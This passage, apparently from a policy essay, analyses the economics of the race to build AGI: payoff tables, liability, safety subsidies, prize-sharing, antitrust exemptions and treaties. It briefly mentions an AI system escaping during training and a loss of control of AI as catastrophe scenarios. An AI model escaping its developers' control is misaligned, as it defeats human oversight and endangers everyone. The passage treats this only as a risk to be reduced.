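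But an accident may change people's view of p as well as D. If it persuades both countries that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the threshold in the basic model doubles from $125 billion to $250 billion, because a leader is less likely to enjoy its prize. Tan also allows that a severe enough accident could lead governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing, so he claims only that a warning shot does little unless it changes the rules.

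### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is large, although people often describe it as one to explain why nobody can stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. But a developer that builds a disastrous system on its own also suffers the disaster, so defecting may leave it worse off.

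The table shows the expected gains and losses, in billions of dollars, for one of two developers. The winner takes $100 billion from the loser, a disaster costs each of them $500 billion, and the chance of disaster is the same whether one or both build.

| | 10% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival pauses | +40 | −20 |
| It pauses and its rival builds | −140 | −180 |
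| Both build | −50 | −100 |

At 10 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a developer whose rival pauses prefers to pause as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If W is the prize and D the loss from a disaster, the change comes at

p = W/(W + D)

That is about 17 per cent here. For a government that counted the full $10 trillion harm to the world, it would be about 1 per cent. So whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much of the harm the racers bear. Governments that care about their citizens may therefore find restraint easier than companies do. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who similarly find that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

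If this is right, an agreement to pause needs trust but not large penalties, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a developer should pause only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will, but with a 50 per cent chance, being 20 per cent sure is enough. Spending on checking what rivals are doing might then achieve more than spending on punishing them.

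Tan's argument holds in the last two rows of the table, where the rival is certain to build. The expected loss from disaster is then the same whether or not the developer joins in, so it doesn't affect the developer's choice. Tan defends the assumption that the rival will build by arguing that the race has already started. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival that sees the developer hold back would do the same, which depends more on people and institutions than on the mathematics.

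A stronger objection is that developers choose how fast to go as well as whether to build. Going slightly faster adds only a little danger and may still win the prize. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule collapses because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

His labs choose one policy at the start and keep to it, so they cannot punish a lab that cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. When the danger of getting ahead of safety is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable if strategies depend only on the current state of the race. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide what their systems can do, because a firm that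 cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is more modest. According to Gan, six AI and chip companies agreed in it to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

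### Paying for safety or shrinking the prize

Where liability falls short, a government could pay for safety instead. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research. In the earlier example, a payment of just over $4.5 billion would persuade the developer to run the test, which would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. But the developer may respond to the extra safety by going faster. Gan finds that if every lab raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would speed up their research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also moved at a common speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

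Limiting firms' computing power seems a more direct way to slow them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on its danger reverses at their critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, so a limit could make it more dangerous. A regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number to tell whether a limit would help.

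Having fewer firms reduces both business stealing and duplicated spending. In the contest model, going from five developers to two saves $30 billion. In Gan's model, going from three to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. But the remaining firms can charge more and have less reason to try different methods. A merger that cost customers $20 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Competition authorities are used to estimating the loss to customers, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the reduction in risk.

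Sharing the prize reduces the reward for coming first without reducing the number of firms. In the safety test example, if the winner keeps $28 billion and pays $18 billion to each of its four rivals, winning is worth only $10 billion more than losing. Skipping the test then gains the developer $0.5 billion, no more than its own expected loss from a disaster. The five firms would also spend $8 billion on the race instead of $80 billion, because a firm that gets $18 billion for losing has little reason to try. That is a saving if the spending they cut would have duplicated work, but a loss if it would have produced something useful.

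Labs could instead share their knowledge. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Publishing can also help people who want to misuse AI, a risk his model does not include.

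The Harris School of Public Policy reports that a government-backed developer that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. But if officials came to see the project as a national contest, it would become another competitor in the race, and one that is harder to sue than a company.

### Agreements between competitors

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the slower speed the rule would set, the others slow somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The labs therefore need to agree to slow down, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.

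American antitrust law leaves some room for safety agreements between developers. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them. He suggests treating an agreement on safety standards or the pace of research differently from one on prices or output. An exemption limited in this way would let labs agree to run the same test before release but not to charge the same price.

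The distinction is hard to apply because slowing research also delays cheaper and better products that would have competed with today's. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect existing firms' profits. If a year's delay cost customers $200 billion, it would have to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least two percentage points to be worthwhile. The labs should not make that judgement, because they would keep any extra profit and bear little of the harm. A regulator could set a common pace for research and let the labs compete on everything else.

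### Rivals in other countries

A national regulator cannot set the pace for a foreign lab. TaxProf Blog describes work by Calderón Gómez and Kane that sorts Pigouvian taxes by whether the market and the harm are local or global. A country can tax sugary drinks on its own because the drinkers and their illnesses are at home. It cannot deal alone with greenhouse gases, or with a race to build AGI, in which developers compete worldwide and a disaster could reach everyone.

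A country that charged $10 billion for skipping the safety test might persuade its own developer to run the test. But the developer could move the work to a country with no charge. The danger would then remain, and the first country would lose the revenue and its power to inspect. If a foreign rival that skipped two such tests took the lead instead, the expected harm could rise to $20 billion.

How much of the race would move to other countries depends on what labs need to take with them. Data centres and large teams are slow to relocate, and a country with many customers can charge for every model sold there, wherever it was trained. But a charge on sales does not cover a system that escapes during training or one that a developer uses only for its own research, and those are among the cases that worry people most.

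A treaty could apply the same rule in several countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make cooperation on it harder. Officials who feared falling behind might also accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. The best time for a treaty is therefore before either side thinks it is about to win.

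Each side would have to be able to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Tan expects monitoring of computing power and independent audits to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, when each country can see that its rival is still years away. Near the end, the same information could make the slower country rush if it showed that it was about to lose. He would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. The country that came second would then have something to lose by deploying an unsafe system, but it would have to trust the winner to share it.
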